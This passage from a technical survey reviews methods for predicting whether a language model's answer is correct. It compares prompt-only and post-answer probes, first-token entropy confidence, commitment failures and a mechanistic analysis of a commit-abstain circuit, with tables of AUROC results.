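| | Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe, same five models (Kale) | Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | Logic | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B (Ni and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Factual recall, after training on mathematics | 0.65 | 0.73 |

A difference of 0.10 in AUROC matters in practice. The model in the study by Ni and colleagues got 64% of the mathematics problems right. Suppose the probe scores for its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets a threshold that keeps 80% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the early probe would then let through about 140 wrong ones and the late probe about 70, giving selective risks of about 22% and 12%.

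Part of the gap may come from how the probes were trained. Ni and colleagues trained the late probe to predict the question's success rate if the answer was right and zero if it was wrong. They also extracted the hidden states differently for the early probe. They note that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the response.

In mathematics, waiting adds 0.10 in Ni and colleagues' study but only 0.03 in Kale's. Kale's late probe was weak, at 0.67, and had far fewer training examples, so it may have missed much of the evidence in the solutions. The larger gain also fits better with the mathematics experiments of Davidov and colleagues, in which monitoring the solution clearly beat deciding from the prompt.

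Much of the benefit may come only once there is an answer to judge. Han and colleagues compared confidence after the first paragraph of a grade-school math solution with confidence after the second-to-last. AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.78 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.66 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Kale trained one probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's output from hidden states before the answer. The second probe's AUROC was 0.73 on factual recall, 0.70 on logic and 0.65 on mathematics, which closes more than half of the gap in each subject. One likely reason is that the first probe's output is a graded probability, a less noisy label than a single right or wrong answer. The second probe also worked on other datasets in the same subject, but it gave no consistent benefit across subjects.

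Writing an answer helps to predict whether the model can solve the question. Yang and colleagues tested how well scores that require no training predict whether Qwen3-4B can solve a mathematics problem at least once in five attempts. They used macro F1, which combines accuracy on solvable and unsolvable problems and is 1 for a perfect predictor. The best score based on the question alone reached 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single written answer and 0.78 for agreement among five answers. A trained probe that used only the question narrowed the gap, reaching 0.71 in a related test.

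### Which tasks lose most from an early decision

Predicting success from the question alone should lose little accuracy on short factual questions, because writing down a name or a date takes hardly any further work on the problem. When Kale trained and tested probes on factual questions, waiting for the answer added 0.06 to the AUROC. Finlay and colleagues found a much larger gain on TriviaQA, but it comes from models trained only on mathematics and an early estimate that was probably undertrained.

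Waiting helps more on problems with many steps. It added 0.09 on logic for Kale's probes and 0.10 on mathematics for those of Ni and colleagues. In these tasks, the model can choose a poor method or make an arithmetic mistake after the early prediction. But Claude's result on logic suggests that a longer answer doesn't always improve the model's stated confidence.

A threshold set on an early estimate may also transfer badly to another subject. Ni and colleagues trained probes on mathematics, where the early and late probes had similar calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.10. On factual questions, the early probe's error rose to 0.27, while the late probe's stayed at 0.10.

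### The time an early estimate saves

Ni and colleagues timed both estimates on eight questions from each mathematics benchmark, running one question at a time on a single processor. The early estimate took 25–44 milliseconds, including reading the prompt and running the probe. The late estimate took 58 seconds on average for MATH500, whose problems vary in difficulty, and 230 seconds for the harder AIME 2024 competition problems. The early estimate was about 1,500 to 5,300 times as fast.

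Nearly all of the difference is the time needed to write the solution. Once the solution is written, the probe adds only about 0.2 milliseconds. A system that answers most questions has to write most of the solutions anyway, so deciding early saves time only on the questions it declines. If it declines 20% of the questions and their solutions would have been of average length, it saves about 20% of the writing.

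The delay also depends on the setup. With faster software and many questions running at once, Ni and colleagues averaged one MATH500 solution every 0.37 seconds. Kale reports that a late estimate takes only 2.2–2.5 times as much inference compute as an early one on a mix of trivia, puzzles and mathematics. Early estimates are most useful when solutions are long and the system has an alternative, such as a search tool or a stronger model.

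### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

An early estimate can predict success without reflecting anything particular to the model. Most models fail on long proofs and obscure facts, so a probe that recognizes such questions will do better than chance. That estimate is still useful for abstention, but it can't identify easy-looking questions that this model gets wrong, and it may become outdated when the model changes.

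In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested how much of a probe's success comes from difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. Given a list of facts and rules, it had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then.

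On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But a predictor using only prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.69. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these, a baseline of token probabilities and question features scored 0.68, the same as the hidden states. Combining them gave 0.73, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.01 to 0.11. The baseline was unusually strong because its features included the correct option, which no operator would know.

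The hidden state at the last prompt token added even less. It raised the AUROC of the question features by 0.03 on the logic questions and 0.01 on grade-school math problems, and both intervals included zero. The interval for the math problems ran from −0.09 to 0.12, so a useful gain there remains possible.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin used 73 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and the probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the baseline. The opening of the reasoning therefore contained information about the particular attempt, but a simple classifier that read only the visible text did about as well, at 75%. On the math problems, the probe's result was 53%, which is compatible with chance.

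A probe that reads only the prompt would score exactly 50% on such pairs, because it gives both answers the same score. This test therefore can't show whether a question-only estimate reflects self-knowledge. A better test is to change what the model can do and see whether the estimate changes too. Yang and colleagues did this by accident in one training run. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to predict which science questions it could solve, and the training destroyed about four fifths of its ability to solve them. As its ability declined, its decisions matched the original labels more and more closely, because it had learned which questions the model could solve before this training.

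Obscure facts are another hard case for early estimates. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events. The confidence GPT-5.4 stated before answering these questions had an AUROC of 0.52, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 0.56. Confidence stated after answering did only slightly better, at 0.58 and 0.62. The language was probably not the main problem, because translating ordinary English trivia questions into Marathi raised the calibration error of the early estimates by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude, whereas the error on the local questions was 0.23 and 0.31 higher than on the English trivia.

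## Confidence at the first answer token and after it

A probe on the last prompt token requires training examples and access to hidden states. A simpler early estimate uses only the next-token distribution, which the model computes anyway. If a model answers the coke question with just a number, its probabilities for the first token already show whether it strongly favors one figure or gives several a similar chance.

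### Measuring confidence at a single token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, define first-token confidence as one minus the normalized entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the position where the answer begins:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i, \qquad K = 100$$

Here $\tilde p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token after rescaling the 100 probabilities to add up to 1. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

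In the coke example, where the model gives 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% to four tokens, the entropy is 1.9 bits out of a possible 6.6, so the score is 0.71. When the model gives 97% to "24", the score is 0.96. An even split between two tokens still scores 0.85, so the score is not a probability of being right, and an operator has to use checked answers to set the threshold.

The method skips spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" to find the first answer token. If the reply opens with the answer, the score is available as soon as the model has read the prompt, so it can be used for input-only abstention. But the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of tokens. In the coke example, the 15% on "I" lowers the score just as 15% on another figure would, although "I" would probably start an abstention.

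### One answer compared with ten samples

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. They mainly compared the score with agreement among samples. The model wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, a second model grouped answers with the same meaning, and the agreement score was the share that fell into the original answer's group. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

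| Dataset | Accuracy | First-token confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 24% | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 59% | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Mean | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did slightly better than sample agreement and used about one eleventh of the computation for generation, even before counting the work of grouping the samples. When Gabriel and Wang repeatedly redrew the set of questions at random, the advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so they conclude only that the two methods perform about equally well.

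The two scores also overlap, with an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.02. Some overlap is expected because each sampled answer begins with a draw from the first-token distribution (adjusted for temperature). The first tokens of ten samples roughly estimate a distribution that the model has already computed exactly.

Even with an AUROC of 0.875, many answers can be wrong if the model knows little about the subject. Suppose again that the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. On 1,000 PopQA questions, a threshold that keeps 80% of the right answers would let through about 190 right answers and 165 wrong ones, a selective risk of 46%. To lower the risk to 20%, the system would have to decline about 88% of the questions, including more than half of those it would have answered correctly.

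Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that they tested only short English answers from memory, used a grader from the same family as one of the models, and didn't try values of $K$ other than 100. On TriviaQA, the score was also slightly lower for longer answers in two of the models, even after they controlled for correctness. Commercial interfaces are another obstacle because they typically give the probabilities of only a few top tokens, as Moslonka and Garnier (2025) note in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. Their detector works with ten per token, so a shorter list might also be enough for first-token confidence.

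### How the first token compares with the whole answer

Among scores that need only one answer, Gabriel and Wang compared theirs only with stated confidence, and not with others such as the probability of the whole answer. In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, using the first token's probability instead of its entropy. (TRACE is unrelated to TRACES, the method for cutting reasoning short.) The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA, the arithmetic word problems in SVAMP, the multilingual questions in MLQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

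| Score | TriviaQA | SVAMP | MLQA | TruthfulQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.820 | 0.763 | 0.745 | 0.613 | 0.735 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| TRACE+ | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.803 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

TRACE+ is a small classifier trained on the entropy and probability of every token in the answer. On trivia, it scored only 0.04 higher than first-token confidence, so most of the usable signal was available at the start. The gain was 0.14 on arithmetic and 0.22 on the multilingual questions. First-token confidence therefore seems to work well only for questions that the model can answer immediately with a name or a date.

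### Where the signal is strongest

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at each position in the answers of Llama 3.1 8B to TriviaQA questions. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and then dropped sharply. The first token's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while the entropy of the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, first-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.83 on three sets of factual questions.

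*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-9B. The log-probability of the first token had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for the average over all tokens.

In longer replies, the signal appears where a false statement begins, which may be far from the start of the reply. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the hallucinated spans. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated span from correct text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the same span was only slightly above 0.5. The typical span was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from correct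 ones.

The figure of 0.8 probably makes the first token look more useful than it is. Most correct tokens continue a word or phrase and have low entropy, whereas the first token of a name or number tends to have high entropy whether or not the name or number is correct. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of false statements with the first tokens of true ones. Snel and Oh also found that the AUROC varied greatly between responses.

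### What an uncertain start reveals

Low confidence at the first token doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue, a procedure they call First-Token Cueing. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy in every model.

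The cue also reveals part of the answer, so someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that began an answer of the same type and had a similar probability. In four models, the continuation had lower entropy after the right token on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained some knowledge that they did not use.

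The models could rarely find the right first character on their own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried all 36 letters and digits as first characters and picked the answer the model gave the highest probability. This raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected an error. One success in 16 is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that first-token confidence measures only the chance that an immediate answer is right. If the model can still reason about the question, low confidence may be a better reason to start reasoning than to abstain.

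### Why later tokens look confident

The chain rule for entropy shows how the uncertainty about an answer divides among its tokens:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(Y_1) + H(Y_2 \mid Y_1) + H(Y_3 \mid Y_1, Y_2) + \dots$$

where $Y_t$ is the $t$-th token. If every possible answer starts with a different token, the first term accounts for all the uncertainty and the others are zero. After "28", the high probability of the remaining tokens is accurate, but it applies to "28.0" given that the answer starts with "28", not to 28.0 as the heating value of coke.

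*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the model is asked for an explanation about Obama and is given the answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model assigns each token a probability near zero up to "Harry Potter" and near the maximum from "Philosopher" onward.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found the same pattern within words. In five models and on four measures of certainty, the later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than the first piece, probably because the first piece helps select the word and the rest only complete its spelling.

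Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about which answer to give. If the first token of a wrong ten-token name has a probability of 10% and the other nine each have 99%, the average is about 90%. A correct one-token answer with a probability of 80% would rank below that wrong name.

Earlier text can also raise a model's confidence in a separate statement that follows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, gave Llama 3.1 8B two-step questions and supplied a right or wrong answer to the first step. They compared the probability of the model's second answer with and without the preceding reasoning. The reasoning raised that probability in 64% of 1,042 cases. Across all cases, the probability per token rose by an average factor of about 1.35. The shift was about as large when the first answer was far from correct as when it was right.

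A system can still decide after the first token, because it can store that token's entropy or track the highest entropy so far, which never falls as the model writes.

### Several spellings of one answer

Yeom and colleagues use the term commitment step for the position at which the model begins the answer itself. In short replies from instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), this is usually the first token. They point out that entropy at this step has two sources, because a model may spread its probability over different answers or over different ways of writing the same answer. To separate these, they add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin an accepted form of an answer $c$:

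$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $S_c$ is the set of those tokens, $q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. For the first token, the model gives a probability of 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", which presumably begins "Cathedral". Together with some rarer forms, the tokens that begin the right answer total 50%. But the most probable single token is "Mos", at 31%, so greedy decoding starts a wrong answer.

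A model can also abstain when it knows the answer, because the same answer can begin in several ways. If the model divides its probability evenly among three ways to begin one answer, its first-token confidence is 0.76. If it divides its probability evenly between two different answers, its confidence is higher, at 0.85, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Grouping sampled answers by meaning avoids this problem, which may be why combining sample agreement with first-token confidence helps a little.

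The problem is smaller in large instruction-tuned models. When such a model chose a wrong first token despite giving the right answer substantial probability, nearly all of that probability was typically on one spelling. In the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, choosing among groups of equivalent tokens instead of single tokens corrected only about 2% of these errors. In most of the errors, a wrong answer was more probable than the right one.

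### Errors that begin with an acceptable token

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability of at least 20% at the commitment step. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of each model's errors. The table splits the commitment failures of five of these models by whether the first token could begin an accepted answer.

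| Model | All errors | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Acceptable first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

Across all nine models, 79% of the commitment failures began with an acceptable token and went wrong later, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" but the answer is Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues interpret commitment failures as cases in which the model had the right answer available. That interpretation is doubtful for this group because, as they acknowledge, a high probability for "Adam" may reflect Adam Levine all along. Commitment failures with a wrong first token are better evidence that the model had the answer available, but they make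 up only 3–10% of each model's errors.

A gate that checks confidence only at the first token can miss errors that begin acceptably. Suppose the model splits its probability equally between 24.8 and 24.2 as the heating value of coke. Both answers start with the token "24", so first-token confidence is 1, but the answer has at most a 50% chance of being right. The uncertainty appears only at the last digit. The gate can still catch an error that begins acceptably if the model was uncertain about the first token, so the counts in the table don't show how many of these errors it would miss.

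Checking the second token as well would help more with small models than with large ones. For errors in which the second token departed from every accepted answer, Yeom and colleagues found that the average entropy at that token was 3.19 for Qwen3.5-0.8B but 0.43 for Qwen2.5-72B. In the two largest models, about 80% of the errors with an acceptable first token also had an acceptable second token, and entropy at that second token was no more than 0.10. A threshold at either position would probably miss many of these errors.

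These errors may be less common than the table suggests. Sok and colleagues found that the model's top choice was the right first token in only 7.4% of errors, averaged over 16 models. Errors with an acceptable first token make up 21% of the total across all nine models in the table. The figures differ partly because Yeom and colleagues accept the first token of any listed alternative answer, while Sok and colleagues count only the first token of the main answer.

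Grading probably matters too. Yeom and colleagues count an answer as wrong unless it contains an accepted answer word for word, and by this rule Llama 3.1 70B got 45% of the questions right. Sok and colleagues used different prompts and a language model as the grader, and measured 91% for the same model on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be right answers worded differently from the accepted ones.

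### Whether the signal disappears after the answer begins

Yeom and colleagues also report that evidence about correctness is concentrated at the commitment step. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer 500 questions in complete sentences and aligned the responses at the token where the answer began. The AUROC of $P_{\text{mass}}$ for the right answer was at chance two or more tokens before that token, peaked at it, and returned to chance within a few tokens. Taken at face value, this would strongly support checking at exactly that token.

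However, part of the rise and fall follows from the definition of $P_{\text{mass}}$, which counts only tokens that can begin the answer. Once the model has written "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", the next token will be a period, and the probability of beginning "Paris" again is close to zero. It is just as low after a wrong answer, so it can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same is true earlier in the sentence, when the next token is "capital" or "of". $P_{\text{mass}}$ would therefore return to chance even if the model still had full information about whether its answer was right.

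An operator also can't use the measure, because computing it requires knowing the right answer. The probability of the written token can be computed without it, but in these full-sentence answers that probability was a weak signal throughout, with an AUROC that stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 around the commitment step and didn't peak.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for the wrong responses. Its main text reports an average probability of 77% on the right answer at the commitment step, while an appendix reports almost no probability on it at any step. If the 77% is correct, greedy decoding would usually have chosen an acceptable first token, so most of these errors must have arisen later.

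Probes are a better test of whether information is lost. Yeom and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states just before and just after the first token, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For four instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC was 0.747 before and 0.751 after. For the same models without instruction tuning, it rose from 0.72 to 0.75, so the information was still there one token later. This agrees with the longer comparisons by Kale and by Ni and colleagues, in which probes usually did better after the answer than before it. The signal that fades in short answers is mainly the entropy of individual tokens.

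### Errors made with high confidence

A threshold on entropy can't remove a wrong answer without also removing the right answers that have the same entropy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right and 100 wrong with a first-token confidence of 0.99, and 300 wrong with lower confidence. A threshold just below 0.99 removes the 300, but 100 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 14%. A threshold above 0.99 removes every answer. If the operator allows a selective risk of at most 10%, the system can't answer any of the questions.

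Such errors are common. *HACK* (2025) studied hallucinations about facts that the models could otherwise state correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes confident errors mainly to false information that the model has learned. Sampling more answers won't expose such an error if the model repeats it every time.

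Instruction tuning seems to make larger models put more probability on wrong first tokens. Yeom and colleagues examined cases where a model chose a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to the right answer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 31% in the smallest model to 57% in the largest. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, it rose from 33% to 49%. In versions without instruction tuning, it stayed around 30% at every size.

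A model can also be confident in an answer because the answer is common. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, warn that in classification tasks a model may confidently give a common label without having understood the input. Their correction multiplies the entropy by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the label's prior probability, then takes the logarithm. Rare labels therefore count as riskier than common ones with the same entropy, so the system looks up documents more often before giving them. But the correction makes a confident error with a common label look even safer.

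*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models learn to express uncertainty, their remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty scores are least able to detect. A first-token threshold may therefore help a model that already abstains when unsure less than it helped the older models it was tested on. To catch the remaining errors, a system needs other evidence, such as a document that gives the right figure.

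### When an opening phrase comes first

If a reply starts with a phrase such as "The higher heating value of coal coke is", the model's confidence in the first token is a poor guide to its confidence in the figure that follows. A model that nearly always opens with "The" has a first-token confidence close to 1, whether or not it can give the right figure. If it divides its probability between "The" and "Coal", its first-token confidence is lower, but only because the wording is uncertain.

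The simplest remedy is to prompt the model for the answer alone, as Sok and colleagues did. This doesn't work with every model. Yeom and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning often began with line breaks even when asked for a short answer, and some of the smaller tuned models began with "The".

The system can instead let the model write the opening phrase, then decide at the first answer token, before showing the answer to the user. This takes only a few more tokens, but the system has to recognize where the answer starts. Picking the highest-entropy token is unreliable. In Qwen3.5-9B's full-sentence answers, that token was the start of the answer in only 20% of responses and within one token of it in 32%. Even at the correct position, the entropies of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so results from one-word answers may not carry over to sentences.

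A system that uses the highest entropy anywhere in the reply doesn't need to locate the answer within it. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this score did better than the first token's probability on all four tasks. But the system can't compute it fully until the reply is finished.

A sentence can also contain more than one uncertain choice. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, entropy rises where the model settles on Britain as the subject and again later where it chooses the name Nicola. A check at the first point can't detect a mistake in the name.

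## How answering and abstaining compete inside the model

In the coke example, the entropy of the first token reflects two choices, whether to answer and which figure to give. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* isolates the first choice and traces it to particular parts of the network. Other researchers have traced it to signals that mark a name as familiar or unfamiliar.

### The commit–abstain margin

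The paper divides the vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ has 17 tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and the commitment set $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the others. To choose the 17, the researchers ran ten models on 1,000 unanswerable questions, collected the first tokens of replies that declined to answer, and had people check how those replies continued. The commit–abstain margin is the difference between the highest logits in the two sets:

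$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives 40% to "24" and 15% to "I", the margin is $\ln(40/15)$, or about 0.98. Greedy decoding starts with a token that counts as answering if the margin is positive, and one that counts as abstaining if it is negative.

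The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from five families. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, for reasons that differ between the three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern unsolved problems or future events, so nobody knows the answers. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

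The sign of the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Under greedy decoding, the sign only shows which set the first token belongs to, so this figure measures how often the first token matches the kind of reply that follows. Most of the other 2.4% began as answers and then switched to abstaining.

### A predictable choice that is often wrong

The margin tended to be higher on answerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 over 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it was also positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The paper treats this as the main problem, but its detailed results show that the opposite error was just as common. The table gives averages over the ten models.

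| Benchmark | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favors answering | Answerable, but margin favors abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Mean | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The sign of the margin, measured before the first token, therefore predicted whether a model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. It matched the right decision only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

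On MuSiQue, the margin ranked questions best but also produced the most false abstentions, so zero was the wrong threshold there. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, because "answerable" means only that the documents contain the answer, and a small model may be unable to combine them correctly.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one SQuAD passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election, and the question is, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The paper counts this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects the question's false premise. The reply would probably count as an abstention under the broader grading rule in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*.

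The wording of the prompt can also cause unnecessary abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered that option. Without the option, the models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper concludes that the models were able to answer, but a model would also score 66% if it could answer only about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. Such a model should answer these questions if the penalty for an error is one point, but abstain if it is three. The models' explanations were less defensible than the abstentions, because they attributed at least 94.6% of them to the questions being objectively unanswerable.

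### Splitting the margin among components

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that transforms the information at one position. Every head and sublayer adds its output to a running vector, and the final logits depend on the total. The margin is therefore also a sum:

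$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = d(x)^\top c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k$ is the output of component $k$, and $d$ is the direction in which the vector must move to favor the top answering token over the top abstaining one. The term $\kappa$ collects what doesn't come from any component. A positive $v_k$ pushes toward answering and a negative one toward abstaining. (The formula treats the final rescaling of the vector as fixed.)

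In one case, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels this an open research problem, but the model answered "Yes". Its margin for answering over abstaining was +7.94, and a single MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27. The other parts added up to about −0.3, slightly in favor of abstaining.

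### Finding the components that matter

A large contribution may be the same on every question, in which case it doesn't help the model decide. To find the components that do affect the decision, the researchers put gates on 72 to 87 candidates in each model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained all the gates together to minimize

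$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x (2y - 1)\,\Delta(x \mid G)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, and $B$ is the number of questions in a batch. The training therefore raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones.

The researchers then ran two more rounds of training from the resulting gates, one that pushed every gate open and one that pushed every gate shut. They labeled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open when pushed shut, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed shut when pushed open. If a gate moved whichever way it was pushed, they treated its component as irrelevant. To keep its label, a component also had to receive it in at least eight of ten runs from different random starts.

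The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP sublayers. In Llama 3.2 3B it had 53 components, 33 of which promoted commitment. Starting with fewer than 90 candidates guaranteed a small circuit, but quadrupling the number of candidates in three models added only one to three components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers. The researchers also added up, layer by layer, the contributions made before the model wrote its first token. On unanswerable questions, the running total grew more positive over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. It then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and dropped too late. They conclude that a push to answer builds up and that a later correction is often too weak to overturn it.

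### Misleading labels

The gating method doesn't actually test whether a component pushes toward answering or abstaining. As the paper's appendix explains, a gate responds to the difference between the component's average contributions on the two kinds of question:

$$\text{diff}_k = \mathbb{E}[v_k \mid \text{answerable}] - \mathbb{E}[v_k \mid \text{unanswerable}]$$

The appendix gives the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes toward answering, but the first value minus the second is −1.2, so the method labels it abstention-promoting. A more troubling case would be a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward abstaining only when the question is unanswerable, as a good abstention mechanism should, but the difference is +2, so the method labels it commitment-promoting.

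The labels therefore show whether a component helps distinguish the two kinds of question or blurs the distinction. The results of the removal experiments fit this description better than they fit the names. The table gives the share of all test questions on which the decision changed.

| Components removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
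|---|---|---|---|
| "Commitment-promoting" | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |
| "Abstention-promoting" | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |

When the commitment-promoting components were removed, Llama 3.1 8B switched from abstaining to answering on 60% of the questions and never switched the other way. If these components mainly pushed toward answering, removing them would have led to more abstention. The paper calls the result counterintuitive and concludes that the components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. That is plausible, but it undermines the explanation that one group of components pushes toward answering and another corrects it, because some of the components that produce abstention may be in the commitment-promoting group.

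The researchers also multiplied the components' outputs by factors of up to 3, and this time the components had the effects their names suggest. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components reduced false abstentions from 32% to 21% but raised the share of unanswerable questions answered from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had almost exactly the opposite effect. Neither change reduced the total number of errors, so amplification worked much like moving the threshold for answering.

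Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 10 or more nearly eliminated false abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones by similar factors never eliminated unsupported answers. The paper takes this as evidence that the abstention signal is intrinsically weak. But at such strengths, one component's output overwhelms the rest of the vector. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a model too disrupted to write a sensible reply would usually be counted as answering.

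### A better decision from the same evidence

Adding the contributions discards information, since two questions can have the same margin for different reasons. The researchers trained a small network on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. It classified 81.4% of questions correctly, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did, and cut false abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. In the multiple sclerosis case, it estimated a 9% chance that the question was answerable. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components did no better than the sign of the margin.

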